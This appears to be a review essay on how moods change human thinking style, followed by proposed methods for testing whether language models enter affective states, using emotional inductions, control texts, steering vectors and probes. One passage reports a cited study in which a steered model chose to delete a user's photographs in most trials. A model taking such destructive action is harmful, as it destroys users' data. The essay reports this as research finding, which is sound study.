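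Results from other tasks are easier to misread. Gasper and Spencer describe a study in which Inness, Desmarais and Day (2005) told people that they had done 60 per cent of some joint work and asked them to divide the payment. Of the people in a happy mood, 84 per cent split it equally, compared with 90 per cent in a neutral mood and 33 per cent in a sad mood. The usual interpretation is that an equal split is a shortcut, while paying by contribution requires attention to who did what. But paying by contribution also gave the sad people more money. To separate attention from self-interest, an experimenter would have to include people told that they had done only 40 per cent of the work.

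More thinking can also lead to worse answers. A number that people have in mind before they make an estimate, called an anchor, tends to pull the estimate towards it. Some researchers think this happens because people look for reasons the anchor might be right. Several of the experiments that Gasper and Spencer cite found stronger anchoring in sad people than in happy ones, but Jundt and Hinsz (2002) did not.

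Researchers can also test whether an effect depends on deliberate thought by limiting people's capacity for it. In 2008, Small and Lerner asked people in angry or sad moods to judge a welfare case. The sad people favoured more help than the angry ones, but the difference disappeared when participants had to keep something else in mind. This suggests that the emotions affected people's judgements by changing what they thought about while deciding. It does not show that the sad people thought more than the angry ones, because both groups may have thought equally hard and reached different conclusions.

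### Stereotypes and scripts

Gasper and Spencer describe an experiment on stereotypes in which people in a happy or neutral mood read about a case of alleged misconduct. Half of them learned that the accused belonged to a group with a reputation for that kind of behaviour. Happy people judged him more guilty if they had learned this, but people in a neutral mood did not.

Bodenhausen and colleagues (1994), in *Happiness and stereotypic thinking in social judgment*, then tested why happy people make more stereotyped judgements. Two further experiments suggested that the cause was neither happy thoughts taking up mental capacity nor excitement disrupting thought. In another, happy people again made more stereotyped judgements, unless they expected to be held accountable for them. Telling happy people to pay attention to a message's content likewise removed the effect of happiness on persuasion.

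An experiment on scripts that Herbert Bless and colleagues published in 1996 is also evidence against the laziness explanation. Participants followed a story about a familiar kind of event while working on a second task. Happy people relied more on their general knowledge of how such events go, and they also did better on the second task. If they had simply been making less effort, they should have done badly on both. Bless's theory predicts this result, which counts against Mackie and Worth's theory.

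Gasper and Spencer list twelve publications in which happy moods made people more likely to use stereotypes than neutral or sad moods did. Stroessner et al. (2005) add that the effect appears particularly when nothing warns people against stereotyping. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, at least in the published literature. But the number of supporting papers is weak evidence of how large the effect is, because the effect is sensitive to procedure (a warning removes it) and journals have tended to favour positive results.

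### Anger compared with sadness

Bodenhausen and colleagues (1994), in *Negative affect and social perception*, found that angry people made more stereotyped judgements than sad people, who did not differ from people in a neutral mood. In two persuasion experiments, angry people also relied more on the speaker's credibility when deciding whether to agree with an unpopular position. Anger and sadness are both negative emotions, so valence alone cannot explain these differences.

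Tiedens and Linton's 2001 experiments had similar results. Gasper and Spencer report that people who felt angry, content, or sad about something certain paid less attention to the quality of a message than people who felt worried, surprised, or sad about something uncertain. Disgust, which involves certainty, also led to more stereotyping than fear did. The comparison between the two kinds of sadness is especially informative because they share a name and differ only in certainty.

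*Influences of Happy, Sad and Angry Moods on the Processing of Persuasive Communication* reports nearly the opposite for anger. Sixty-four people read strong or weak arguments for adding fluoride to drinking water. Argument quality had the most influence on angry people and the least on happy people, with sad people in between. With only about eleven people in each of the six groups, this order could easily be due to chance. More experiments support the finding that anger increases the use of shortcuts, but they don't explain why these angry readers were so attentive.

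Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson (2008) had people play a game in which they decided whether to shoot targets who might be armed, some of whom wore an Islamic headdress. Happy players shot more of the targets in headdresses, which is consistent with relying more on a stereotype. Angry players shot more targets of both kinds, so anger increased aggression without increasing the bias. If the game had included only targets in headdresses, the angry players' extra shots would have looked like stereotyping.

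Combining many studies hasn't settled the question either. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* pooled 55 results from 6,805 people and found an average correlation of −0.03 between anger and attitude change, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anger did increase persuasion when the arguments were strong or when the anger was relevant to the message. Much of this research concerns political and health campaigns that set out to make people angry about their subject, so it provides little evidence on whether unrelated anger, such as anger at a rude driver, makes someone read a message about fluoride less carefully.

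### The forest and the trees

Breadth of attention looks like the easiest part of thinking style to measure, because experimenters can use shapes with no emotional meaning. *Attending to the Big Picture* (Gasper and Clore, 2002) reported an experiment in which people reproduced a drawing from memory. People in sad moods were less likely than people in happier moods to guide their attempts with a general idea of what the whole drawing represented. Gasper and Spencer cite more than six other studies in which happy people attended more to the overall shape of a figure and sad people more to its parts.

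Later researchers have questioned both the effect and its cause. In 2008, Gable and Harmon-Jones tested their idea that a strong drive narrows attention. In one experiment, 32 people saw pictures of desserts or rocks before a letter task. Each display was a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as a T made of small O's, and people had to find a target that could be either the large letter or the small ones. After the desserts, they found large letters more slowly and small letters faster than after the rocks. Domachowska and colleagues repeated the work in 2016 and found the slower responses to large letters but not the faster responses to small ones.

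*No Correlation Between Mood or Motivation and the Processing of Global and Local Information* (De Luca, Verschoor and Hommel, 2023) then reported four online versions with about 80 people in each, none of which showed the effect. People still responded faster to large letters than to small ones, as they usually do, and rated the desserts as more pleasing and more desirable than the rocks, so the task worked in other respects. In the two versions with the original timing, the response times were about 5 and 14 times more likely under a model in which the pictures had no effect on breadth than under one in which they did. This is evidence that the effect is absent or very small, not just a failure to detect it.

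De Luca and colleagues retested the work of Gable and Harmon-Jones, not that of Gasper and Clore, and a picture of a cake is a weaker way to produce a mood than a sad memory. But they also measured people's mood at the start, and it was generally unrelated to breadth of attention. They cite Bruyneel and colleagues (2013), whose earlier attempts to widen attention with a happy mood also failed.

On the feedback account, such failures may have occurred because the participants had no dominant style for a mood to affect. Huntsinger and his colleagues tested the account by first getting people to focus on either wholes or details. According to Gasper and Spencer, happy people in these experiments attended more to wholes than sad people did when a focus on wholes had been made dominant, and less when a focus on details had. Similar reversals appeared for anchoring, creative thought and the use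 of group membership to judge people.

The statistics behind at least one such result are weak, though. Isbell, Rovenpor and Lair (2016) had angry and sad people do a map task that encouraged them to look at either the whole or the parts, then counted their abstract statements in an open-ended task. *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 64)* (2018), a critical review on the research statistics blog Replication Index, reports that the effect of emotion depended significantly on the version of the map task ($F(1,73) = 6.33$, $p = 0.014$). But among people who had looked at the whole map, the difference between angry and sad people was not significant ($p = 0.077$). The review gives the size of this difference as $d = 0.55$ (the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group). With about 19 people per group, the 95 per cent range for this estimate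 runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.2, so the true effect might be large or absent.

Methods of this kind may also be unreliable. FORRT's *The effect of global versus local processing styles on assimilation versus contrast in social judgment* lists three failed replications of an earlier experiment in which focusing on wholes or parts was supposed to change how people judged others. If such tasks don't reliably change people's thinking style, they can't reliably reverse a mood's effect on it. Researchers need to replicate the reversals in a large study that first confirms that the task changed people's focus.

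### Creativity

Schwarz's theory also predicts that happy people will try more unusual ideas. Gasper and Spencer report three meta-analyses that compared people in an experimentally induced good mood with people in a neutral mood. Each found that people in the good mood were more creative, with average effects of $d = 0.30$, 0.32 and 0.52.

These numbers are easier to interpret as a chance of winning. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the probability that a randomly chosen happy person is more creative than a randomly chosen person in a neutral mood is

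$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. For $d = 0.30$ this is 58 per cent, and for $d = 0.52$ it is 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if mood had no effect. The effect could matter across many people, but it would be a poor way to work out one person's mood from the ideas they produced.

It is less clear whether good moods produce more creativity than bad ones. Davis (2009) concluded that they do, but Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad (2008) found no difference. Neither found a significant difference between bad and neutral moods. The effects of different bad moods may cancel out when researchers combine them. Baas and colleagues found that fear reduced creativity slightly, with a correlation of −0.12, but sadness and boredom may have different effects.

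Sad people may also have unusual ideas and then discard them. In experiments that Gasper and Spencer cite, sad people were creative when it was clear that creativity was appropriate and wanted. Mood might affect whether people accept an odd idea more than whether they think of it. Researchers can't tell these effects apart by counting finished answers, but they could with a record of the ideas people considered and rejected.

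### Risk

In 1983, Johnson and Tversky had people read a short account of a tragic event and then estimate how often various misfortunes occur. The account raised their estimates for many kinds of risk. To the researchers' surprise, the rise was no greater for risks that resembled the one in the account. A happy account lowered the estimates by a similar amount. If the tragic account had raised estimates through associations with specific risks, reading about a fatal fire should have raised estimates for fires more than for heart disease. A general bad mood explains the even rise better, although a network in which sadness is linked to every kind of misfortune would also produce it.

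Whether a mood is good or bad does not fully explain how it affects thinking. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern appeared both in people who were habitually fearful or angry and in people made to feel those emotions in the experiment. Differences in how certain and in control people felt helped explain the pattern.

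In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated the first three of these experiments with 780 Americans recruited online. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. They replicated the links between emotion and optimism about risk, but did not replicate the links between emotion and willingness to take risks. Chambers (2024), the editor who recommended the report, headed his summary "Mixed evidence".

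A fearful person who expects more accidents shows a change in the content of her thoughts, while one who avoids a gamble at known odds shows a change in how she decides, which is a matter of thinking style. The finding that held up is closer to a change in content. But it isn't simply a case of unpleasant moods bringing gloomier thoughts, because anger is also unpleasant and is associated with optimism.

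According to Lu and Feldman's plan, the replication concerned dispositional emotions, meaning how fearful or angry people generally are. It therefore did not retest whether frightening someone changes the risks they take. A person who has always been timid may avoid gambles for many reasons unrelated to a passing fright.

Studies generally find that fearful people are more cautious about risk, but a meta-analysis found that the size of the effect varied widely. The effect was larger when the outcomes were tangible, such as money, and when the participants were clinically anxious, but much of the variation remained unexplained. The larger effect in clinically anxious participants suggests that it partly reflects what people are generally like. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), who combined eight experiments, also found preliminary evidence that fear or anger about the risk itself has different effects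 from fear or anger with an unrelated cause. A researcher looking for a change in thinking style needs to study emotions with an unrelated cause, because fear of a particular danger may only reflect what someone knows about it.

Evidence outside the laboratory suggests that good moods encourage gambling. People buy more lottery tickets when local sports teams have won and when the weather is sunny. But they may do so because they feel lucky, because they are out of the house, or because risky choices seem safer when they are happy. Only the last would be a change in thinking style.

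### Effects firm enough to use as a benchmark

A benchmark needs a known direction, independent support, and a measure that distinguishes style from content. No effect here fully meets all three conditions. The table shows how far each effect can be used.

| Effect | Record | Use as a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Argument quality matters less to happy people than to sad people | Found by Bless and colleagues and in the weather version; Hughes found less sensitivity in bad moods than in neutral ones | Direction only |
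| Happy people are more creative than people in a neutral mood | Three meta-analyses, with $d$ from 0.30 to 0.52 | Direction and rough size |
| Happy people rely more on stereotypes and scripts | Twelve supporting publications on stereotypes; accountability removes the effect | Direction, if nothing warns people against it |
| Angry people use more shortcuts than sad people | Conflicting experiments | None yet |
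| Happy people attend to wholes, sad people to details | Many older studies; four failures by De Luca and colleagues in a related experiment | None |
| Making a focus on details dominant reverses the effect of mood | Several experiments, but the method for changing focus has failed elsewhere | None until a large replication |
| Fearful people are more pessimistic about risk than angry people | Held up in the registered report for habitual emotions | Direction, but closer to content than style |
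| Fearful people take fewer risks than angry people | Not supported in the registered report; fear studies vary widely | Weak |

The strongest evidence is for effects in happy people, and the evidence that sadness makes people more careful than normal is weaker. Sad people stereotyped as much as people in a neutral mood. Bad moods had no clear effect on creativity, and they made Hughes's readers less sensitive to argument quality. The result on dividing payment is an exception, but self-interest complicates it. Many experiments that seem to show that sadness makes people more careful could instead show that happiness makes them less careful. Distinguishing these explanations requires a neutral group as well as happy and sad ones.

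In Davis's meta-analysis, moderately intense moods affected creativity more than very mild or very strong ones, and the effects were larger when a cover story hid the purpose of the mood induction. Gasper and Spencer suggest that people may not notice a very mild feeling and may recognise a very strong one as irrelevant to the task. If so, making people sadder should at some point weaken the effect on their thinking style, even as their thoughts become gloomier.

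## Whether a change of style shows an affective state

Suppose a language model works through a puzzle more carefully after reading a sad story. The claim that the story put it into an operative affective state rests on an argument of roughly this form:

1. An emotion with an unrelated cause changes thinking style in people.
2. Activating the concept of an emotion, without the emotion itself, does not.
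3. After an emotional induction, the model shows the same kind of change on an unrelated task.
4. Nothing else explains the change.
5. So the model is probably in an operative affective state.

If nothing else explains a model's change in thinking style, the change shows an affective state, whatever happens in people. But researchers can't check every other explanation inside a model, so the claims about people matter. If people's thinking style changed only when the emotion was present, that would be some reason to treat such a change as a sign of emotion elsewhere. If emotion concepts can change people's thinking without the emotion, they may do the same in a model.

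Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows where the argument gets its strength. Let $A$ stand for the model being in an operative affective state and $X$ for the change of style. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid X)}{P(\text{not }A\mid X)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)} \times \frac{P(X\mid A)}{P(X\mid \text{not }A)}$$

The left side is the odds of the state after we see the change, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction is the probability of the change with the state divided by its probability without the state. In people, mood's effects on style are mostly modest and depend on the task, so the numerator is probably well below 1. Most of the disagreement is about the denominator. If emotional words would produce the change just as often without the state, the fraction is 1 and the change is no evidence of the state.

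### Coloured paper and smiling faces

Several experiments suggest that people's thinking style can change while their mood stays the same. In Soldat, Sinclair and Mark's *Color as an Environmental Processing Cue* (1997), students solved problems printed on red, white or blue paper. Students with little motivation to think hard did worse on red paper than on white or blue, but highly motivated students did equally well on all three. The colours did not affect the students' moods, although people in a pilot study thought red paper conveyed more happiness than blue. In a second experiment, blue paper helped with complex problems but not with simple ones. *Affective Cues and Processing Strategy*, by Sinclair, Soldat and Mark, describes a real midterm examination printed on the same colours of paper. Students with blue papers did better, especially on the difficult questions.

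Accuracy is only a rough guide to thinking style. Soldat (2001), in *Colors, Smiles, and Frowns*, instead compared responses to strong and weak arguments for requiring students to pass comprehensive examinations before graduating. In the first of three experiments, 87 students read the arguments on red or blue paper and rated the idea from 1 to 9. On blue paper, the average rating was 6.32 for strong arguments and 4.02 for weak ones. On red paper, the averages were 6.26 and 5.42. Students with red paper rated their mood at 3.24 out of 5 and those with blue paper at 3.31, so red, the cheerful colour, had not made students noticeably happier.

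In the second experiment, 60 students read the arguments aloud to a listener who was secretly working with the experimenter and either smiled or looked serious. Again, the students' reported moods did not differ between the two conditions. In the third, 55 students read the arguments on a screen, and a smiling or serious face appeared between arguments for about 13 thousandths of a second. None of the students could identify what had appeared. Soldat reports no measure of mood for this experiment.

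The table shows how much better strong arguments did than weak ones in each condition. $D$ is the difference between the two gaps, as in the experiments on sad and happy readers. The standard errors are calculated from Soldat's published test statistics.

| Cue | Gap with blue paper or a serious face | Gap with red paper or a smiling face | $D$ | Standard error of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured paper | 2.30 | 0.84 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
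| Listener's expression | 1.47 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Flashed faces | 1.55 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

Soldat found a significant result in all three experiments, but the main test adds the gap under the positive cue to twice the gap under the negative one. The result could therefore be significant even if the two gaps were equal. Judged by $D$, only the paper experiment comes close to showing a difference, and the flashed faces give almost no evidence of one. If the three cues have the same true effect, the combined estimate of $D$ is about 1.1, with a 95 per cent range from 0.1 to 2.1. The students who saw serious faces also recalled more arguments, 3.86 against 3.11, but this difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

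The effect is therefore plausible but not firmly established. It may also come more from red paper than from blue. In a pilot study for the 2001 experiments, 64 people rated the feeling the colours conveyed, and their ratings of blue paper did not differ reliably from the middle of the scale. Red paper may have made readers less careful, as a good mood seems to.

Soldat describes supporting evidence from another group. In a 1997 experiment, Ottati and colleagues showed people a video of someone speaking with a happy, neutral or angry face. Viewers with little motivation relied more on stereotypes when the speaker looked happy, although their own feelings had not changed.

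Schwarz's theory predicts results like these, because he expects signals of safety or trouble from the surroundings to affect thinking style just as feelings do. The theory is one of the best explanations of how moods change thinking style, but it also implies that style can change without a mood. Someone who uses it to argue that emotion changes style therefore cannot assume that every change in style comes from emotion.

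### Emotion concepts without the emotion

Red paper is a cue that all is well, which is not quite the same as activating the concept of happiness. Zemack-Rugar, Bettman and Fitzsimons, in *The Effects of Nonconsciously Priming Emotion Concepts on Behavior*, came closer to testing concepts alone. They flashed words to the side of where students were looking, too briefly for the students to notice. Some got words related to guilt, such as "blameworthy", and others got words related to sadness, such as "gloomy". The students then rated their feelings and divided a 50-dollar gift certificate between CDs or DVDs and school supplies.

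Guilt-prone students assigned about 20 dollars to the discs after the guilt words and 26 after the sadness words. Among the other students, the words made no reliable difference. The words also didn't affect how guilty, sad or generally bad anyone reported feeling. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a five-minute task in between, guilt-prone students assigned 26 dollars to the discs after the guilt words and 33 after the sadness words. Two further experiments showed a similar pattern in how much time people would give to an unpleasant task for charity.

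The spending results are fragile. Both were close to the usual threshold for significance, and neither reaches it if the analysis includes the ten people in each experiment whom the researchers excluded for suspecting that the tasks were connected. The results also concern what people chose, not how they thought. A guilt-prone student who did not choose the discs may have considered them as carefully as anyone else.

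Even so, Zemack-Rugar and colleagues' explanation could apply to thinking style. They argue that people who regularly deny themselves treats when they feel guilty come to link guilt with self-denial, until the concept of guilt can produce the behaviour without the feeling. Someone who regularly double-checks things when worried might form a similar link between worry and checking.

Other research gives the emotion itself a larger role. In *Constructing emotion*, researchers primed people with ideas about fear or anger, or with neutral material, and then put them in either an unpleasant, highly aroused state or a neutral one. The unpleasant state made the world seem threatening only to people who had been primed with fear. This suggests that the concept worked by shaping a feeling that was already there. But the result concerns the content of people's thinking rather than its style, and it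 shows that the feeling wasn't enough on its own to make the world seem threatening either.

A direct test of the claim that emotion concepts alone leave thinking style unchanged would compare people primed with an emotion concept with people in that emotional state. Innes-Ker and Niedenthal (2002) compared primed concepts with induced states. Havas, Glenberg and Rinck (2007), in *Emotion Simulation During Language Comprehension*, cite them for limited interactions between mood and lexical decisions, which are judgements about whether a string of letters is a word. Innes-Ker and Niedenthal also suggested that the networks connecting emotions in memory may not include factual knowledge about emotions, in which case being sad and thinking about sadness could have different effects. But word recognition speed measures what comes to mind easily, so a difference there would not show that primed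 concepts leave thinking style unchanged.

In people, it may be impossible to separate thinking about an emotion completely from feeling it. Halberstadt, Winkielman and colleagues (2009) treat emotion concepts as embodied, which means that thinking about anger involves some of the bodily responses of being angry. They found that the emotion people had in mind when they saw an ambiguous face affected how they later perceived the face and how they spontaneously mimicked it. On this view, priming the concept of anger in a person also produces a little anger. A language model has no facial muscles, so we can't tell from this evidence whether its concept of anger works in a similar way.

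The cue experiments that found no change in mood also relied on what people said about their feelings. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) asked whether emotional reactions that people aren't aware of can influence their behaviour. If they can, a student might react emotionally to a flashed face and still report an unchanged mood. The experiments therefore can't rule out an operative affective state, because such a state needn't be felt.

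Someone who claims that only an affective state changes thinking style can say that any cue that changes style must have produced an unfelt state. They then need evidence of that state other than the change of style, such as an effect on a different kind of task. Otherwise, no result could refute the claim, and "affective state" would just mean whatever changed the style.

### What counts as the same change in a model

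Psychologists disagree about how sadness affects thinking, so researchers need to say in advance which human pattern they expect a model to show. Otherwise, they will usually find a theory that fits the result. A model that becomes more careful after a sad story fits Schwarz's theory. One that becomes less careful fits the certainty account if the story ends in a definite loss, and the feedback account if the model was careful to begin with.

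Similar-looking output may also come from different processes. Suppose a model's reasoning trace is twice as long after a story about grief. The model might have checked more possibilities, or it might have written longer sentences and repeated itself because the story did. Only extra checking would resemble the closer analysis that sad people are thought to do.

An unrelated task is also harder to find for a model than for a person. A story about a sick dog gives no information about who sits where in a seating puzzle, but a model has learned which kinds of text tend to occur together, even when they have no logical connection. In human writing, solemn passages may often come before careful, formal prose. A solemn story could then make a model's reasoning more careful, much as a serious face might affect a student, even if the story never mentions sadness.

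### Four explanations of a change

The simplest explanation is spreading valence. A sad story makes unpleasant words and ideas more likely in whatever the model writes next. If the model then considers a bet, it may dwell on losing and turn the bet down, which looks like a cautious style. If this explanation is right, anger and sadness should have similar effects because both are unpleasant, and the model's approach to a puzzle with no good or bad outcomes should change little.

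Valence does not seem to spread so simply in people. Storbeck and Clore (2008), in *The Affective Regulation of Cognitive Priming*, cite a 1983 experiment in which sad people were no faster to recognise unpleasant words and happy people no faster to recognise pleasant ones. In their own experiment, students listened to 12 minutes of Mozart or Mahler and then judged words, each shown after another word. Students who had heard Mozart decided whether a word was good or bad about 5 per cent faster if the word before it was of the same kind, but the match made no difference to those who had heard Mahler. Other students sorted the words into categories, and an earlier word from the same category helped only those who had heard Mozart.

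These results suggest that a lower mood weakens associations of many kinds, whereas in Bower's network it would activate the gloomy ones. Activating the concept of sadness should not weaken the link between two animals, so the effect, if reliable, could help distinguish a mood from a primed concept. But the students who heard Mahler rated their mood at about 5 on a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), so they were less happy but not really sad. Storbeck and Clore also excluded 23 of the 223 students because the music hadn't changed their moods as intended, so the groups were no longer fully random.

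A second explanation is that the model has learned which behaviour tends to go with each emotion. In novels, a furious character might sign a contract without reading it, and a frightened one might check the locks twice. A model trained to predict such writing may learn that jumping to conclusions tends to follow the word "furious". It could then reason hastily about a neutral puzzle because hasty reasoning is a likely continuation. These learned links could differ between anger and sadness, so evidence that the two emotions have different effects would count against spreading valence but not against this explanation.

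Learned links should reproduce how people write about emotions, which may differ from how emotions affect them. For example, popular stories often show grieving people as distracted, while many mood researchers associate sadness with care. The links should also depend on whose emotion it is. If a story describes a furious driver and a calm passenger, a model writing as the passenger should show little haste. Models that learned from different writing should also show different habits, just as the guilt words affected only guilt-prone students.

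A model may also change its style to comply with what it interprets as a request. Someone who writes "You are furious" and then sets a puzzle might be asking for the puzzle to be solved in a furious way. A model trained to follow instructions may solve it that way, and some models openly reason about the emotion they have been told to show. The effect should shrink if the user explains that the emotional text is left over from another job and asks for the best possible answer. Activation steering contains no request, so it should produce less of this effect, although a steered model might interpret its own angry sentences as a sign that it is meant to be acting.

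The remaining explanation is an operative affective state. If this explanation is correct, different ways of inducing the same emotion should have similar effects, including on tasks that people rarely connect with that emotion in writing. The effects should also disappear if researchers could remove the internal condition while leaving the story in the input. Persistence alone would not be enough evidence, because the guilt words still affected spending after five minutes.

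| Explanation | Anger compared with sadness | A neutral puzzle | What should change the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading valence | Similar effects | Little or no change | Making the task's outcomes more or less emotional |
| Learned links | Different effects, following what people write | Changes if writing links the emotion to a way of thinking | Changing who has the emotion, or the writing the model learned from |
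| Compliance | Different effects, following what the model thinks the user expects | Changes if the model thinks the user wants it to | Making clear that the user wants no acting |
| Operative state | Different effects if the states differ | Changes | Removing the internal condition while leaving the text |

A single result will rarely decide between these explanations, and more than one may be true. A model might have learned from human writing that anger goes with haste, and the same training might have given it an internal condition that makes it hasty across many tasks. If it has such a condition, the state explanation would be true even though the condition came from text. Evidence that each effect comes from a separate association, with no common condition behind them, would count against a state.

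### A reckless courier, a well-read model and an actor

A language model might guess at the answer to a logic puzzle after reading a story about a courier who runs red lights, ignores the delivery instructions and guesses the door code. The story names no emotion and gives no reason for the courier's hurry. The model may have picked up haste directly from the story, without using a concept of anger, or taken the story as a hint about how the user wants it to work. Spreading valence predicts little change unless the story is unpleasant. An affective state could explain the guess only if the story had induced one, for instance because the model took the courier to be angry.

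If this story makes the model as hasty as a story about a furious courier does, we have no reason to attribute the haste to anger. But a bigger effect from the furious courier would not prove that anger was responsible. Writers usually give furious characters more reckless things to do, so the second story may simply contain more haste. We can learn about the effect of anger from this comparison only if both stories describe the same actions.

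A language model may have learned from psychology papers that sad people analyse arguments closely and happy people use shortcuts. It could then reproduce these patterns without being in either mood, so a match with laboratory findings is weak evidence of an affective state, even when those findings contradict popular beliefs about emotion. Papers also describe when the effects disappear, so a model that skims arguments after a cheerful story but reads them closely once someone attributes its mood to the weather may be reproducing a published finding too.

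Findings that have failed to replicate can help show where a model's change of style comes from. De Luca and colleagues could not confirm that pictures of desserts narrow people's attention to small details. If a model concentrated on small letters after reading about a delicious cake, it would match a published claim that may not be true of people. That would suggest it had learned the pattern from writing about people. The opposite test would use a pattern that researchers have found in people but not yet published, since the model could not have read about it.

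Acting shows how complying with a request to seem angry differs from being angry. Two actors might play a furious man so similarly that the audience can't tell their performances apart. One keeps his own thinking calm, and if someone hands him a tax form during the interval, he fills it in as carefully as usual. The other prepared for the part by remembering a time when somebody cheated him, and he is still angry in the interval. He makes careless mistakes on the form, although nobody has asked him to.

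An actor who fills in a tax form during the interval is doing a task outside the performance, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of an interval. An experimenter can tell the model that the role is over, but the earlier text usually remains in the input, and the model may treat the new task as another scene. If it then makes careless mistakes, they might come from an affective state or from continuing to play the role.

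A model can also act out an emotion and have the operative state at the same time. Suppose a model portrays an angry character using an internal condition that also makes it hasty with puzzles, bets and tax forms, even when the user wants care. That condition has the causal role of anger, so it meets the definition of an operative affective state even though it began as part of a portrayal. If the model is instead hasty only when it thinks the user wants it to be, compliance is the better explanation.

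### When no change appears

A model might be in an operative affective state without any change in its style. In people, moods often have no effect when the task already requires careful thought, and coloured paper made no difference to the motivated students in Soldat and colleagues' study. A model that has learned to check every answer may resemble those students, because sadness cannot make it examine more seatings if it already examines every possible one.

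Emotional prompts may also weaken the effect researchers are looking for. Many of these prompts state why the model is supposed to feel an emotion, and people who know their mood has an irrelevant cause tend to stop letting it affect their thinking. A model that does the same might be in an affective state without changing its thinking style. A story can also evoke two emotions with opposite effects, such as anger at a burglar and fear that he will return, so that the average style stays the same.

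Finding no change of style may reveal little about whether an affective state is present, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a researcher gives a 20 per cent chance that a story has induced a state. She expects a change of style 60 per cent of the time if it has, and 50 per cent of the time if it hasn't, because learned associations or compliance could also produce one. Seeing a change raises her estimate to 23 per cent, and seeing no change lowers it to 17 per cent.

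Now suppose she controls for the other explanations so well that a change would appear only 5 per cent of the time without a state. Seeing a change would raise her estimate that a state is present from 20 to 75 per cent. Seeing no change would lower it only to about 10 per cent, because she expects a state to leave the model's style unchanged 40 per cent of the time. To learn more from a missing effect, she would need a task on which an operative state would almost always change the model's style.

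## How to test for a change of style in a language model

Researchers can test whether a change of style requires an affective state by separately giving a model the concept of an emotion, an instruction about style, and a meaningless disturbance. They can then check whether any of these changes the model's style in the same way as the emotional induction.

Suppose researchers want to know whether sadness makes a model analyse information more closely. They start many separate conversations, each with a short text followed by an unrelated task, such as rating arguments for a new bus route or solving a seating puzzle. Only the opening text differs between conversations.

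### The texts to compare

| Opening text | Example | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | How a library sorts returned books | How the model works after reading something of the same length |
| Sad induction | The model's dog is ill, and it is waiting for the test results | The whole effect of the induction |
| Description of sadness | A clinical entry on sadness, with no characters or events | The effect of the concept |
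| Angry induction | The model's dog is ill because a neighbour put out poison | Whether another unpleasant emotion has the same effect |
| Style instruction | The library text, then "be careful and check each step" | Whether the task can detect extra care |

The neutral text matters because any extra text might change a model's answers. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral models, which played a card game without a scene, with models that played it after an imagined emotional scene in their conversation. A difference between them could come from the emotion or from having any scene in the conversation.

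The clinical description should use about as many words for sadness as the story does. It should not describe how people think when they are sad, because a sentence about brooding might prompt the model to brood. Researchers should also check whether the description induces an emotional state, using the same test they use for the story. If it induces a weaker version of the story's state, the comparison will understate that state's effects.

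Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but under the certainty account they should have opposite effects on thinking. The sad owner, who is waiting for test results, should analyse closely, while the angry owner, who knows whom to blame, should rely on shortcuts. Experiments on people have produced conflicting results about anger, so a model could fail to match this prediction and still be in an affective state. If a model did show opposite effects, that would be evidence against spreading valence, but not against learned links or compliance. To test for compliance, researchers can add a note to half of the conversations, in which they say that someone pasted the opening text there by mistake.

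The instruction to be careful checks whether the task can detect a change of style. If even that instruction has no effect, finding no effect of sadness on the task would be very weak evidence that sadness doesn't change the model's style.

### Checking the induction

Ho and colleagues had models imagine a scene that would produce an emotion, without naming the emotion, and then had the same models rate the valence and arousal. They ran this 40 times for each emotion on six models. Two models, Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, gave overlapping ratings for anger and sadness, so they left those models out of the main experiment. This was sensible, since an induction that doesn't separate two emotions can't show that they have different effects.

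Such ratings are still weak evidence that the induction changed the model, because a model can identify a scene as angry from the text alone. Models can also fail to report a change. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered models along a direction that earlier researchers had associated with pain. At about the strength those researchers had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials, even though the steering stayed on while they answered. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. The steering also affected choices. When one model was offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80 per cent of trials under the pain direction and in at most 29 per cent under a sadness direction.

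A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, so researchers also need to look at what the model writes. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated steered texts from 0 to 7 for each of six emotions and for how comprehensible they were. Comparing these ratings shows whether steering can produce the emotion at a strength that keeps the text comprehensible.

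A steering direction may not do what its name suggests. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that are good at detecting a concept but suppress it when researchers add them to a model. A direction that picks out sad texts could therefore make a model's writing less sad. The mismatch was smaller for Ferrara's pain direction. At the usual strength, 9 of 10 completions of "I feel:" contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but none of the test's 160 completions, at any strength, mentioned physical pain.

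### Controls for steering

Adding almost any sufficiently large vector to a model's activations will change what it writes. To compare vectors fairly, researchers need a common scale for their strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set the strength as a fraction of the length of the hidden state:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the hidden state, and $c$ is the chosen fraction. If $c$ is 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the hidden state in every model. The unscaled directions that Wu and colleagues computed ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the hidden state's length across one family of models, so the same setting was mild in some models and strong in others.

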